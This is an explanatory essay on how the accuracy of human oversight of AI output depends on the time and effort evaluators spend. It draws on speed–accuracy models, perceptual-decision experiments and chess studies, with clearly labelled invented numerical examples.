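# How the accuracy of human oversight changes with the time and effort spent on it

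## What it means for accuracy to depend on time

Human oversight of AI means having people judge what AI systems produce so that someone can correct or reject what is wrong. In a typical case, a person with no legal training reads a question about contract law and an AI system's answer, then has to say whether the answer is right. The person may have one minute or twenty. Most people would expect the longer check to be more accurate, but how much more accurate depends on the question, the person, and how they use the extra time.

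People who evaluate AI output sometimes spend less time than they would need to read all the material. In *Pander Score* (2026), a study of AI systems' tendency to defer to their users, people rated items with a median length of 340 words. Reading that much takes about 82 seconds at an ordinary pace, but the median rater spent 49 seconds. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people evaluated AI-written legal work, and the instructions limited them to twenty minutes per evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. Some of the tasks came with documents of more than a hundred pages.

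These judgments matter because developers use them to train models. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the outputs they preferred, so the model learns mistakes that raters make consistently. People also audit finished systems and monitor them in use. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) describes human judgments as critical at every stage of the process and counts limited attention and limited expertise among the bottlenecks.

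The accuracy of human judgments probably still matters even if AI systems now do much of the rating. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift towards AI-generated feedback, which weakens human feedback as a corrective, but also notes that safety frameworks and regulations still require human oversight. If people make fewer of the judgments, more will probably depend on each one.

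Whether those people should take longer is unsettled. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that researches the risks of advanced AI), asks whether giving raters "more time to reflect" would "help or hurt the alignment process". It could hurt because slower raters produce fewer judgments to train on.

### The accuracy–time curve

Suppose many evaluators judge many AI answers, with exactly one minute for each, and someone records the share of judgments that are correct. They then repeat the test with two, five and twenty minutes per answer. Plotting the share of correct judgments against the time given to each judgment produces an accuracy–time curve.

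Psychologists have measured curves of this kind for simple, quick choices, such as which of two symbols is on a screen. They often replace the share correct with sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart. For someone checking AI answers, sensitivity depends on how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Each rate converts to a z-score (its position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations), and sensitivity is the z-score for right answers minus the z-score for wrong ones. An evaluator who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a sensitivity of zero, whether they accept most answers or few.

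The standard form of the curve, as *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives it, is

sensitivity(t) = λ(1 − exp(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that.

Here t is time. The delay δ is how long it takes before the evaluator can do better than guess, which includes the time needed to read the question. The rate β determines how fast sensitivity rises after that. The ceiling λ is the sensitivity this evaluator would approach with unlimited time and the same information.

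As an invented example, suppose the delay is half a minute, the rate is 0.3 per minute and the ceiling is 2. The last column converts sensitivity to the share of judgments that would be correct if the evaluator had no bias towards accepting or rejecting.

| Time per answer | Sensitivity | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.28 | 56% |
| 5 minutes | 1.48 | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 1.88 | 83% |
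| 20 minutes | 1.99 | 84% |

The four minutes after the first minute add 21 percentage points of sensitivity, and the last ten minutes add about one. This is because the curve is exponential. At a rate of 0.3 per minute, the remaining gap to the ceiling halves every 2.3 minutes, so each such interval adds half as much sensitivity as the one before.

Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, express the same curve directly as the proportion of correct choices between two options. The proportion stays at 0.5 (chance) until the delay has passed, then rises towards a ceiling.

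The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Wickelgren, the psychologist behind the equation, warned that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" and offered the exponential only as an example. Real data sometimes rise gently at first, whereas the formula starts abruptly, and in those cases an S-shaped curve may fit better. The experiments behind the formula also deal mostly in fractions of a second, so it applies only by analogy to someone who spends twenty minutes reading about surgery. The analogy could fail because such a person may find nothing for fifteen minutes and then come across the one page that settles the matter.

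Even so, it is useful to distinguish when accuracy rises above chance, how fast it then rises, and where it levels off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes an experiment in which people with high or low working memory capacity had to name the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the confusing strings, the two groups started to beat chance at about the same moment and appeared to level off at the same accuracy, but their accuracy rose at different rates. An experiment with a single intermediate deadline would have shown that one group was less accurate, but not that a little more time would close the gap.

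More time does not raise a low ceiling on accuracy. UK AISI gives the example of people who judge code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. This is the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to reward an AI system correctly when people cannot efficiently judge its work. The term also covers methods for solving the problem, which try to turn a hard judgment into easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI system might help the rater, or two systems might argue opposite sides while a person decides between them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describe the task as amplifying a weak or sparse human signal. A method that works would raise the ceiling, or at least help people reach it sooner.

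### Assigned time and chosen time

A curve of accuracy against time shows what extra time does only if an experimenter or a rule fixes the time (assigned time). When evaluators decide how long to spend (chosen time), they spend longer on what they find hard, so the curve also reflects difficulty.

*Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* reports an experiment in which twenty-one people judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, at a difficulty tuned to each person. With a 1.4-second deadline and a heavy fine for missing it, they were right 77.8% of the time and took a median of 0.70 seconds. Without the deadline, the same people were right 86.8% of the time and took a median of 1.19 seconds. The dots were equally hard in both conditions, so the nine-point difference is an effect of the deadline.

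Records of chosen time can show the opposite pattern even when time helps. Take one easy answer and one hard one, again with invented numbers:

| | Correct after 1 minute | Correct after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy answer | 90% | 98% |
| Hard answer | 55% | 70% |

Extra time improves accuracy on both the easy answer and the hard one. If evaluators must spend one minute on each, their average accuracy is 72.5%; if they must spend ten, it is 84%. Suppose they instead choose how long to spend, and take one minute on the easy answer and ten on the hard one. Their quick judgments will be right 90% of the time and their slow ones 70%, because the slow ones are about the harder answer. A manager who sees only these two figures might conclude that long deliberation makes judgment worse and tell the evaluators to hurry, which would lower their accuracy on the hard answer from 70% to 55%.

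Ratcliff and McKoon review the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to act on. The difficulty of the item affects the quality of the evidence, while an instruction to be fast or accurate affects how much evidence the person requires before answering. A long response time could therefore come from poor evidence, which goes with more errors, or from requiring more evidence, which goes with fewer.

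Sorting responses by how long they took can mislead even when every item is equally hard. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines and set accuracy at 50% for the shortest, 70% for the middle one and 90% for the longest. In one version, wrong responses came slightly later than right ones on average. Accuracy then fell with response time within each deadline, although it rose from one deadline to the next. Time logs from real reviewing work almost always record times that reviewers chose themselves, so they are weak evidence of how giving reviewers more time would affect accuracy.

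Spending longer on hard cases is also not always sensible. UK AISI cites work on how a person should ideally divide time between choices. According to that work, very easy and very hard choices should both be made quickly, because the easy ones don't need more time and the hard ones wouldn't benefit enough from it. Whether people judging AI output behave this way is another of the agenda's open questions.

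### Time and effort

Time is easy to measure but is an imperfect proxy for effort, because someone can sit in front of an answer for twenty minutes without paying attention to it. The interface in *Pander Score* held raters on each item for at least a quarter of its estimated reading time. A timer like that can stop raters from clicking straight through, but it doesn't ensure that they read the item.

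Effort here means what a person does with the time. An employer can increase it by paying for correct judgments or asking people to be careful, and evaluators can increase it by looking things up. Most of these also change how long people take. Heitz recounts how Fitts rewarded people with points for quick choices. In one condition a fast mistake was penalized more than a slow correct answer, and in the other the slow correct answer was penalized more. People adjusted their speed and accuracy accordingly, even without verbal instructions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with various kinds of AI help. Every kind of help lengthened the time per task, plain search results the most, and a bonus seemed to slow raters down further. If accuracy rises under a bonus, the cause may be the extra minutes or closer attention within each minute, and separating these requires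 an experiment that varies them independently.

Incentives do not reliably affect accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people question an AI system about topics such as medicine and contract law, and told some of them about a possible £6 bonus. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference to accuracy. This is a weak test, because the bonus depended only indirectly on what participants did. They would win it if the same AI system did much better on similar questions when it imitated their way of asking questions, and nobody won it.

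Looking things up differs from thinking harder because it brings in new information. A person who doesn't know Lojban, a constructed language, could spend an afternoon comparing two Lojban sentences and still have to guess which is the better translation. A dictionary raises the highest accuracy that person can reach. Twenty minutes of evaluation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluator had a search engine.

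### Confidence, and the rare wrong answer

Evaluators usually report their confidence along with their judgment, and whoever uses the judgment may act on both. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. A well-calibrated person is correct on about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence.

Accuracy and confidence need separate measurements because time can change one without changing the other. For example, an evaluator might be right 70% of the time after one minute and say "70% sure", then still be right 70% of the time after twenty minutes but say "90% sure". A curve of accuracy alone would show no change, even though the evaluator is now overconfident and the judgments are more dangerous to rely on.

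The Brier score, a common measure, reflects this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. In this example it worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. This matters in practice because in a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in an AI system's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

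Overall accuracy can also mislead because it depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI system gives 400 answers and 300 are right. An evaluator who accepts all of them is 75% accurate but catches no errors, so is useless as oversight. Another evaluator who rejects 50 of the 100 wrong answers and 50 of the right ones is also 75% accurate. The two evaluators differ in sensitivity (0 against about 0.97). A simpler way to show the difference is to report accuracy separately for the answers the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

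Recchia and colleagues saw this in the experiment with the bonus, where the AI's initial answer was right on three of each participant's four questions. Some participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This produced no significant overall benefit, but it made those participants more accurate on the questions where the AI was wrong, which is where checking is most useful. Yet they had worse Brier scores than the others. The researchers attribute this to the others mostly deferring to the AI, since confident deference scores well when the AI is usually right.

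Wrong answers that people approve are the most likely to do harm, because there may be no later check to stop them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do research, "human approval does not indicate correctness" on hard-to-supervise tasks, and systematic errors may go undetected. Wrong answers also get harder to study as they get rarer. UK AISI notes that auditors may struggle to keep paying attention when nearly all the material they review is fine. Rare errors also have little effect on overall accuracy. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, an evaluator who catches every error can score at most one percentage point higher than one who accepts everything. A plot of overall accuracy against time would therefore look almost flat even if the extra time let evaluators catch every error.

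## Simple choices in the laboratory: why accuracy levels off and slow answers are often wrong

The clearest accuracy–time curves come from choices that take a second or two, because the experimenter knows the right answer, can control the response time to within a fraction of a second, and can collect enough judgments to plot a separate curve for each person.

Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, asked five people to judge whether a static image had shifted left or right by one of three small distances. A "go" cue came at one of ten delays, between zero and two seconds after the image appeared, and people had to answer within 250 milliseconds of the cue. Psychologists call this the response-signal method. Unlike an ordinary deadline, which lets people answer early, the cue makes them answer at a set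 moment with whatever information they have gathered by then.

Everyone's sensitivity stayed at zero for about the first third of a second, then climbed steeply and levelled off. For one participant on the largest shift, the fitted curve corresponds to about 72% correct after half a second, 86% after one second and 87% after two. On the smallest shift, the same person's accuracy levelled off at about 59%. The start of the curve is less certain than the rest, because people missed the 250-millisecond window on 20% to 75% of trials when the cue came immediately.

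One of the two answers also paid more, and four of the five people favoured it, most strongly when the cue came early. An evaluator who has no time to read an AI system's answer may similarly rely on a default, such as the belief that the system is usually right.

Accuracy sometimes keeps rising after the first second. Bronfman, Brezis and Usher (2016), in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, showed thirteen people two flickering disks and asked which was brighter overall. People were right 72.9% of the time after watching for one second, 76.7% after two and 79.6% after three.

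### Evidence that accumulates

The drift-diffusion model explains why such curves rise quickly and then slow down. It treats the person as keeping a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. A positive total favours the right answer and a negative total favours the wrong one. In the notation of *Knowing When to Move* (2026), with s for the noise, the total x changes in each instant by

dx = v dt + s dW.

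The drift v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer arrives. The term dW is a random push that is equally likely to be toward either answer, and s sets its size.

Suppose an experimenter stops the person at time t, and the person picks whichever answer the total favours. The steady part of the evidence has added up to vt. The random pushes are independent of each other, so their variances add up, to s²t. The total therefore follows a bell curve with mean vt and standard deviation s√t. The person is right if the total is above zero, and the probability of that is

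P(correct) = Φ(vt / s√t) = Φ(v√t / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, use this argument to show that accuracy rises with time whenever someone else decides when the person stops.

Extra time brings diminishing returns because the evidence grows in proportion to time and the noise in proportion to the square root of time, so doubling the ratio of evidence to noise takes four times as long. In an invented example where v/s is 0.5 and time is measured in minutes, accuracy is 69% after one minute, 84% after four and 98% after sixteen. The first three extra minutes add 15 percentage points, and the next twelve add 14.

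Real data follow the square root only for a while. *Vision for the blind* describes experiments with drifting dots in which the weakest motion that people could judge fell with the square root of viewing time for about 400 milliseconds, and people stopped benefiting from more time at about 450 milliseconds. Accuracy with the flickering disks also improved less than the square root predicts. If each second of flicker were equally informative, someone who is right 73% of the time after one second should reach 81% after two and 85% after three. Bronfman's participants reached 77% and 80%.

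In the pure model, accuracy eventually reaches 100%, so something else must explain ceilings like the 59% above. Gao and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. Old evidence may fade from the running total, or early evidence may suppress later evidence. People may also stop accumulating evidence once the total is large enough, even while the image is still visible. Or the drift may vary between items, so that people tend to get some items wrong however long they look.

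An accuracy–time curve alone can't separate these explanations. This matters for setting time limits, because an instruction to keep looking could help if people stop attending too early, but not if the trouble is in the items. Bronfman and colleagues found some evidence of uneven attention by briefly changing the brightness in one fifth of the viewing period at a time. In the short trials, the first fifth affected people's choices more than the second. In the three-second trials, the first and last fifths both affected choices more than the second. People were evidently not weighting all the evidence equally, which a perfect accumulator would do.

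The explanation in terms of items can be written as a formula. If drift varies across items along a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation η, accuracy at time t is Φ(m√t / √(s² + η²t)), where s is the size of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As t grows, the noise stops mattering and accuracy approaches Φ(m/η), the share of items whose drift is positive, meaning the evidence points to the right answer. With unlimited time, the person gets all of those items right and all the others wrong.

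### Items that mislead

An item with negative drift is misleading. For example, an AI system's answer might be wrong but well written and full of correct detail, with its one error where the evaluator doesn't know to look. Most of what the evaluator notices then counts in the answer's favour.

The next table adds misleading items to the invented example. Ordinary items still have v/s = 0.5, misleading items have v/s = −0.25, and the mix is 80% ordinary and 20% misleading.

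| Time per item | Ordinary items | Misleading items | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 69% | 40% | 63% |
| 4 minutes | 84% | 31% | 73% |
| 16 minutes | 98% | 16% | 81% |
| 64 minutes | nearly 100% | 2% | 80% |

More time makes judgments of misleading items worse. At one minute, random noise still leads to some correct judgments because it can outweigh weak evidence for the wrong answer, but this rarely happens later. Overall accuracy peaks at just under 82% after about 22 minutes, then falls towards 80%, because by then the evaluator has almost nothing left to gain on ordinary items and is still getting worse at judging misleading ones.

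The share of the evaluator's mistakes that are on misleading items also rises with time, from about a third after one minute to about nine in ten after sixteen. Longer checking in this example removes the mistakes caused by haste but leaves those caused by persuasive evidence.

An evaluator who assumes that every item is ordinary should give their answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2v|x|/s²)) of being right, where v is the drift of an ordinary item and |x| is the size of the running total. Among misleading items that the evaluator gets wrong, the average total gives a confidence of 71% after one minute, 88% after four and 99% after sixteen. The evaluator can't feel the error, because a growing total feels the same whether it favors the right answer or the wrong one. Recchia and colleagues saw something similar when people researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident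 in the wrong ones too.

Evaluators would be less overconfident if they knew about misleading items. An evaluator who knew the proportion of misleading items and both drift rates would be only about 76% confident at the point where the naive evaluator is 99% confident. Real evaluators seldom know these figures, and the figures would change if an AI system got better at producing plausible errors.

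### Stopping when there is enough evidence

In the drift-diffusion model, people who choose their own time stop when the total evidence reaches a boundary, +b for one answer or −b for the other. According to *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence*, one model of this kind fits data from monkeys judging moving dots, both when the experimenter sets the duration and when the monkey chooses when to answer. In such a model, if the experimenter leaves the dots on after the total has reached a boundary, the extra viewing doesn't improve accuracy.

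With boundaries, the probability of being right is 1/(1 + exp(−2vb/s²)), and the average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(vb/s²). Moving the boundaries apart makes answers slower and more accurate. For the ordinary items in the example, an evaluator who uses boundaries can reach 84% accuracy in an average of 2.3 minutes, compared with 4 minutes per item if the time is fixed. Reaching 98% takes an average of 7.2 minutes with boundaries and 16 minutes with a fixed time. Boundaries save time because the evaluator can decide early when the evidence is clear and keep the time for other items. Giving every item the same number of minutes loses this saving, though it stops people from setting their boundaries too close together.

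Under these assumptions, slow answers are exactly as accurate as fast ones. When the total hits the boundary, the odds that the answer is right are exp(2vb/s²) to one, however long that took. A slow answer took longer to reach the same amount of evidence. Yet in many experiments slow answers are less accurate, so either the items differ in difficulty or the boundary moves.

### Why slow answers are often wrong

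Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, studied how long people should deliberate when they don't know beforehand how hard a choice is. A person in their model chooses between two options of unknown value, receives noisy evidence about both, and loses a fixed amount of payoff for each unit of time spent. The person should stop once the gap between their estimates of the two values reaches a threshold, which the paper proves shrinks over time, eventually to zero.

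The person has two reasons to settle for less certainty as time goes on. The more evidence they already have, the less new evidence shifts their estimate, so waiting helps less. And if they are still torn after a long time, they can infer that the options are probably about equally good, in which case choosing the wrong one would matter little.

So the late choices are less accurate on average, even though the person has seen more evidence by then. Forcing the person to wait would raise accuracy. But when the person decides when to stop, the quick decisions are mostly those where the evidence happened to be clear, and clear evidence is also more common on easy items. Fudenberg and colleagues show that these two selection effects together outweigh the benefit of the extra evidence.

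Accuracy can drop steeply as choices take longer. Fudenberg and colleagues give an approximate formula for the boundary. With the parameter values they used for simulations in the 2015 version, choices made after two units of time would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 74% after four units and 60% after eight. The units are arbitrary, and with other parameter values accuracy would fall more gradually.

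The result holds for one person facing one kind of problem, provided that they have a correct idea of how much difficulty varies. It doesn't imply that slow people are less accurate than fast people. Someone who is less willing to spend time on a problem will require less evidence before answering, which makes them faster but less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies of reasoning puzzles in which the people who answered quickly were more often wrong. A team could therefore find that each reviewer's fast judgments are more accurate than their slow ones, even though its fastest reviewer is the least accurate.

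One part of the argument applies poorly to checking AI output. A mistake hardly matters in a choice between two nearly equal options, but approving a subtly wrong answer may do as much harm as approving an obviously wrong one. A falling boundary, which requires less evidence as time passes, can still be the best policy. *Time-varying decision boundaries* considers tasks with a right and a wrong answer in which half the items are easy and the other half contain no usable evidence. The best policy there is to start by requiring a lead of four pieces of evidence for one answer over the other, gradually lower that requirement, and guess by the forty-fourth piece, because a lack of progress is a sign that the item has no usable evidence. According to *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, the best boundary may stay level or even rise with other mixtures of difficulty.

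The experimental results are also mixed. The 2015 version of Fudenberg and colleagues' paper cites work in which slow answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when people had an incentive to be fast. Reinagel (2013), in *Speed and Accuracy of Visual Motion Discrimination by Rats*, found that rats judging moving dots were more accurate when they took longer, even when the strength of the motion stayed the same. By contrast, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, found that professional chess players' faster moves tended to be better, which fits the 2018 theory.

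Where slow answers are less accurate, it probably makes sense to treat slowness as a warning about the item. An unusually slow answer is a sign that the evidence was poor, and the team could ask someone else to review the item.

### How much time a hard item deserves

A person who can recognize a hard item still has to decide whether to persist with it. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, compare two quizzes that pay for each correct answer. It's worth spending some time on each question if you know the subject, but if you know nothing about it, the better strategy is to guess as fast as you can, because thinking won't improve your answers and each guess has some chance of paying.

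Very easy questions need little time either, so the best decision time is longest somewhere in the middle.

How far this holds depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. The table below shows the average decision time that earns the most per hour under two pay schemes. It applies the boundary formulas to an invented job in which one minute passes between items and all items in a batch are equally hard.

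| Strength of evidence (v/s) | Mistakes cost nothing | A mistake cancels a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very easy) | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 11 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 1 | 9 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0.5 (very hard) | 3 seconds | 52 seconds |

When mistakes carry no penalty, the best time to spend on an item rises and then falls as items get harder, as with the quizzes. The very hard items here are as hard as the "ordinary" ones in the earlier example, where an evaluator could reach 84% accuracy with four minutes' work, but three seconds' work gives only 56%. Answering that quickly suits someone who earns money by guessing, but it is a bad way to supervise.

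When a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains, guessing gains nothing on average, and the best amount of time to spend on an item keeps growing as items get harder. This assumes that the evaluator has nothing easier to turn to. Otherwise, time spent on one item is taken from better work, and very hard items should again get little of it. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, proves this for a person who loses a fixed amount per unit of time. As problems get harder, the person's accuracy keeps falling, but the average time they spend first rises and then falls.

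Response times can therefore also mislead a manager about ability. Gonçalves models able people as those who find effort less taxing. In his model they always choose better, but they are faster than others on simple problems and slower on very complex ones, because they persist where others would give up. He also suggests a way to find out which problems are hard when nobody knows the right answers, which is to pay people one extra cent for choosing a particular option and see how many switch to it. More people will switch when the problem is harder.

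UK AISI takes from Masís and colleagues the rule that evaluators should spend little time on very hard items. The rule can fail for misleading items, because evaluators can only give up quickly on items they recognize as beyond them, and a misleading item may not feel hard. The evidence may accumulate smoothly in the wrong direction, and the evaluator will then stop early, satisfied with the wrong answer.

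Masís and colleagues were mainly interested in how slow answers can help a beginner learn, which is an exception to their own rule. They trained 26 rats to tell two objects apart for a reward of water. By the end of training, most of the rats were close to the best balance of speed and accuracy, but early on they took much longer to answer than would have earned them the most water at that stage. At the start, one typical rat missed out on more than 20% of the water it could have earned.

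To test whether responding slowly caused faster learning, the researchers taught twelve trained rats a new pair of objects. They made seven respond more slowly than their previous average and five more quickly. The slow group improved faster, even after accounting for the advantage of looking longer on each trial. In another experiment, rats that met new visible objects slowed down for many sessions, while rats that met invisible or nearly invisible ones slowed down briefly and then sped up. The rats seemed to take extra time only while there was something to learn.

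This suggests letting new reviewers take longer than their immediate accuracy would justify. But the rats found out straight away whether they were right. A reviewer who never learns whether an approved answer was correct gets much less from the extra time, and may just practise the same mistake.

### What the model leaves out

Like the exponential formula, the drift-diffusion model applies only by analogy to checking that takes minutes. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* says the model was designed for binary choices that take less than about 1.5 seconds on average. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* applies it to slower tasks, but responses still averaged two to four seconds.

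Reading is one thing that makes response times harder to interpret. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the model to people whose stated preferences between options are used to align AI systems. The recorded time may include time spent reading the two options before weighing them. The paper's method can adjust for reading time if it is fixed. Separating reading from deliberation is much harder if reading time varies from person to person and each person gives only one judgment. With a 340-word answer, most of the recorded time could easily be reading.

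The model's more serious limitation is that its drift stays constant while a person works on an item. Someone checking an AI system's answer can look up a fact, run the code, or notice that they have been checking the wrong thing and start again. Each of these can change the drift, and even its sign.

On the misleading items from the example, the evaluator is right 31% of the time after four minutes. If they continue in the same way for another four minutes, their accuracy falls to 24%. If they instead open a reliable reference work at the four-minute mark, and the evidence from then on favours the right answer with v/s = 1, their accuracy after eight minutes is 86%, even though the earlier evidence still counts against them.

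## Chess: moves made with more and less time

Chess players may think about a move for a second or for an hour, so chess can show how accuracy changes over the minutes someone might spend checking an AI system's answer. A clock records how long each player takes, and a chess engine (a program that searches through possible continuations) can easily score the move by comparing it with the best alternative. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) used the engine Stockfish 17, which has an estimated rating above 3,600, compared with 2,839 for the highest-rated human player in August 2025.

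Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. Most amateurs are rated between 1,000 and 2,000, and the world's best players are above 2,500. These ratings let researchers compare how much strong and weak players gain from extra time. The same comparison is harder for people who check AI output, because nobody rates their skill as precisely.

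Chess also separates thinking from looking things up, because players can see the whole position and can't consult anything else during a game. Extra time lets them think longer but gives them no new information.

### More time on the same position

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that both experts and novices tend to make better moves when they have more time. One of these studies, by Chabris and Hearst (2003), examined grandmasters' errors in rapid and classical games. Classical games give each player at least two hours, and rapid games give each player between ten minutes and an hour. The rules fix the total time, but players still decide how much to spend on each move, and the positions differ between the two kinds of game.

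*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the first move that came to a player's mind with the move the player settled on within five minutes. The final moves were better, both for ordinary tournament players and for a stronger group with an average rating of 2,194. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because each player's two moves were for the same position. However, the comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of deliberation, because players who had to commit at once might have rejected some of their worst first ideas.

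Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players on four positions. For each position, players had 15 seconds to write down the move they thought best, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four more minutes to calculate, and could then keep or change their first move. Two grandmasters, with help from an engine, graded the moves from 1 (a blunder that clearly loses) to 5 (the best move). The average grade was 3.05 after 15 seconds and 3.36 at the end.

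The weaker players accounted for the gain. The ten strongest, six of them grandmasters, chose equally good moves both times, though they had room to improve, since their moves averaged 3.75 out of 5. But there were only forty pairs of moves from these ten players, each of whom saw four positions, and the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The masters had also just written down a first move, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The study is therefore weak evidence that masters gain nothing from four more minutes, though it is better evidence that they gain less than others do.

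It would not be surprising if stronger players gained less from extra time. Medvegy and colleagues cite a result by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a world champion understood positions better after five seconds than a candidate master did after fifteen minutes. A master's accuracy may stop improving before a weaker player's starts to improve, and still be higher than the weaker player's ever gets.

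Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment online, giving the same four positions to 92 players who were weaker on average than those in the original experiment (*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, 2026). The table gives the average grades.

| | After 15 seconds | After the extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, all positions | 3.05 | 3.36 |
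| Replication, all positions | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Replication, tactical positions | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Replication, strategic positions | 2.41 | 2.75 |

Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were not worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages. The gain of 0.61 is twice as large as in the original study, and the share of optimal choices rose from 7% to 13%. The significance tests printed beside the averages compare tactical positions with strategic ones, so they don't test whether time helped. They also report finding no significant effects in a further analysis of the differences between the two moves, so some doubt remains about whether time helped. Some participants complained that they had too little time to calculate and enter their moves, so typing may have used up part of the 15 seconds.

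In both experiments, extra time helped most in tactical positions, where the best move depends on a concrete sequence, such as a sacrifice that forces checkmate. It helped less in strategic positions, which call for a long-term plan. A player can calculate whether a sacrifice works, but four minutes may not be enough to calculate whether a plan is wise. By analogy, extra minutes might help a reviewer more with a proof or a short program, where each step can be checked, than with an AI system's advice on business strategy.

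Stronger players also gained less within the replication, perhaps partly because their first ideas are better. The first candidate move that masters considered in the original study was significantly better than their second and third. For the weaker players in the replication, the order in which moves came to mind had no significant relation to their quality. An evaluator's first impression probably deserves more weight if the evaluator has as much experience with similar cases as a master has with chess.

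### Blunders in three-minute games

Records of online games can show much more than experiments with a few dozen players about how time interacts with skill and difficulty. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces on the board, because computers have solved all of these. A database called a tablebase lists the result of each position with perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it made this result worse for the player, for example by turning a certain win into a draw.

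In games from a free online server in which each player had three minutes for the whole game, players blundered far more often when their clocks had almost run out. But when they had more than about ten seconds left, the blunder rate hardly depended on how much time remained.

The clock shows the time left for the rest of the game, so the levelling off at ten seconds doesn't show that ten seconds of thought is enough for a move. A player with a minute left may need it for twenty more moves and might spend two seconds on the current one, as might a player with twenty seconds left. The curve may be flat beyond ten seconds partly because these players thought for about equally long.

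Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If there are n legal moves and b of them are blunders, the blunder potential β is b/n. This is how often someone would blunder by moving at random. Real players do much better. Their blunder rate roughly matches that of someone who is c times as likely to play any given safe move as any given blunder:

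blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for players in top international tournaments. The formula then gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Online amateurs | Top tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Top players therefore blunder more often in positions where nine out of ten possible moves are blunders than amateurs do in positions where half are.

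A position's blunder potential also mattered more than the time left. Among players rated 1,500 to 1,599, those with about ten seconds left blundered less often than those with more than a minute left whose positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Blunder potential could even outweigh time and skill together. Players rated 1,200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often at a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1,800 with about 50 seconds left did at 0.8.

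Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on the position's difficulty were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for players' ratings alone and 53% for time left alone. Adding either ratings or time left to difficulty did not improve the predictions. For moves made from the same exact position, predictions were right 62% of the time when based on ratings and 54% when based on the two players' times.

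These figures depend on how much each factor varied in the data. Time left in a three-minute game varies by a couple of minutes at most and only loosely measures thinking time, so its low score doesn't mean that time is unimportant in general. A manager usually can't choose how hard the items are, so time may be one of the few things the manager can change, even if it predicts errors poorly.

Difficulty is more useful for deciding which items to check. In an online quiz, 720 people saw pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and had to say in which position the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time. The statistical model, which relied almost entirely on blunder potential (a crude measure of how many ways there are to go wrong), was right 79% of the time. This suggests that a similar measure for AI output might direct reviewers' attention better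 than their own sense of where mistakes are likely. But blunder potential is easy to compute only because a tablebase already contains the answers.

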